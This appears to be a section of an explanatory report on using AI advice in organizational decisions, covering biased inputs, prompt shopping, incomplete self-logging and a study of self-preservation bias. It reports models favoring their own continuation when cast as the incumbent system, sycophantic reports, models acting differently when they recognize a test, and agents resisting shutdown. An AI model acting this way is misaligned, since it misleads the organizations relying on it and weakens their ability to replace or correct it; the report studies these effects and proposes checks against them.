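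Advice might matter more to a board than to people deciding how much to give to charity, because those people already know what they care about, while a board often lacks facts about a project. In *Better Decisions with Good Advice from Humans or Algorithms?*, Al Hussari, Brück and colleagues varied both the quality of business advice and whether it came from a person or an algorithm. Compared with no advice, good advice led to better decisions and poor advice led to worse ones.

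Schultze and Schulz-Hardt ran three experiments closer to the board's situation, in which people faced a possibly losing course of action. Participants acted in line with expert advice. That is a problem if the experts are biased, and field data suggest that they often lean toward continuing. The experts were human, so the experiments do not show whether people would follow an AI similarly.

An unbiased model can still give bad advice if a biased manager supplies the figures. Suppose the manager of the records system tells the model that the chance of success is 50 percent, when the programmers' estimate is 30 percent. The model then applies the forward-looking rule correctly to the wrong figure and recommends continuing.

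The manager can also keep asking until a model recommends continuing. If it does so in 20 percent of its answers, a manager who asks five times has a 67 percent chance of getting at least one such answer to show the board. Managers could already shop for a sympathetic consultant, but with a model this takes minutes and costs almost nothing. The board should therefore choose who writes the question, and ask to see every prompt and every answer.

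### An AI system's evidence about itself

An AI system that reports on its own performance can create the information asymmetry in the agency model without any intention to mislead.

If the organization counts near misses using the payment-approval system's own log, it may miss some of them. The flaw that makes the system approve a mistaken payment may also make it record the payment as correct.

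If the system records only a quarter of its near misses, the organization's chance of seeing one in three years falls from the earlier 70 percent to about 26 percent. The chance is the same for the much safer system in the earlier example if that system records every near miss, so the organization could not distinguish the two systems using only the log.

Staff can estimate what the log leaves out by checking a random sample of payments themselves. If they find 40 mistakes and the system had recorded 10 of them, it is probably recording about a quarter of all mistakes. With only 40 mistakes to go on, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 14 to 40 percent. The system may also detect large mistakes more or less often than small ones, so staff should check the largest payments separately.

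The agency model also involves a conflict of interest, but this does not require intent by the system either, because the conflict can come from people. The supplier wants the organization to renew its contract and may choose the tests that the system does best on. The manager who introduced the system decides which results reach the board. Training can also tilt a language model's reports toward what its user wants to hear. Bose notes that researchers attribute models' tendency to agree with users to training on people's preferences.

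The system would need something like its own motive only if it slanted its reports to avoid being replaced. Several research groups have looked for this behavior.

### Models told that they may be replaced

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on 1,000 imaginary software upgrades. Each model judged every upgrade twice with the same performance figures, once as the system in service and once as its proposed replacement. The researchers counted how often a model recommended keeping the old system when playing that system, but replacing it when playing the new one.

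The rate of reversals ranged from 3.5 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7 percent for a version of xAI's Grok 4, and 13 of the 23 models exceeded 40 percent. Reversals were most common when the new system was only slightly better. Models cited switching costs and operational risks that the scenario had not mentioned when they played the old system, but dismissed the same costs when they played the new one.

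Switching costs are often real, so a model may be right to raise them. The researchers therefore asked models to judge the upgrades as outsiders too, in the role of neither the old system nor the newcomer. For the models with the highest rates, the outsider's answers were closer to the newcomer's, which suggests that the role of the old system caused most of the distortion.

A low rate does not prove good judgment. In another test, which used real performance figures, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted replacement by nearly any rival, including some with lower scores. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, 89 percent of the time but accepted Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 27 percent of the time, although Migliarini and colleagues considered Claude the stronger rival. An organization that asks its current model whether to change suppliers may therefore get advice that favors waiting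 for the same supplier's next version.

These results do not establish that the models wanted to survive. The researchers assigned the roles in the prompt, and a model may argue for its side because it is playing a part, as o4-mini may have done when it played a troubled vice president. Researchers disagree about other evidence for the same reason. According to Migliarini and colleagues, Schlatter and colleagues reported in 2025 that AI agents had resisted shutdown in a test. Rajamanoharan and Nanda replied that conflicting instructions could explain the behavior.

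Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. One reasoning model reversed its recommendation 33 percent of the time in the standard version and 20 percent when told in the prompt that it was an evaluation. A low rate in a test could therefore understate the problem in real use. But all of these tests were staged, and they do not show that a deployed model has ever distorted a real decision about its replacement.

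An organization can protect itself without settling the question of motive. It can describe both systems to a model without saying which is in place, then ask again with the labels reversed, much as managers can reverse a choice to check themselves for status quo bias. The organization should ignore the recommendation if the model picks a different system once the labels are reversed. Even a consistent recommendation depends on the performance figures, which should come from people or tests that neither system's supplier controls.
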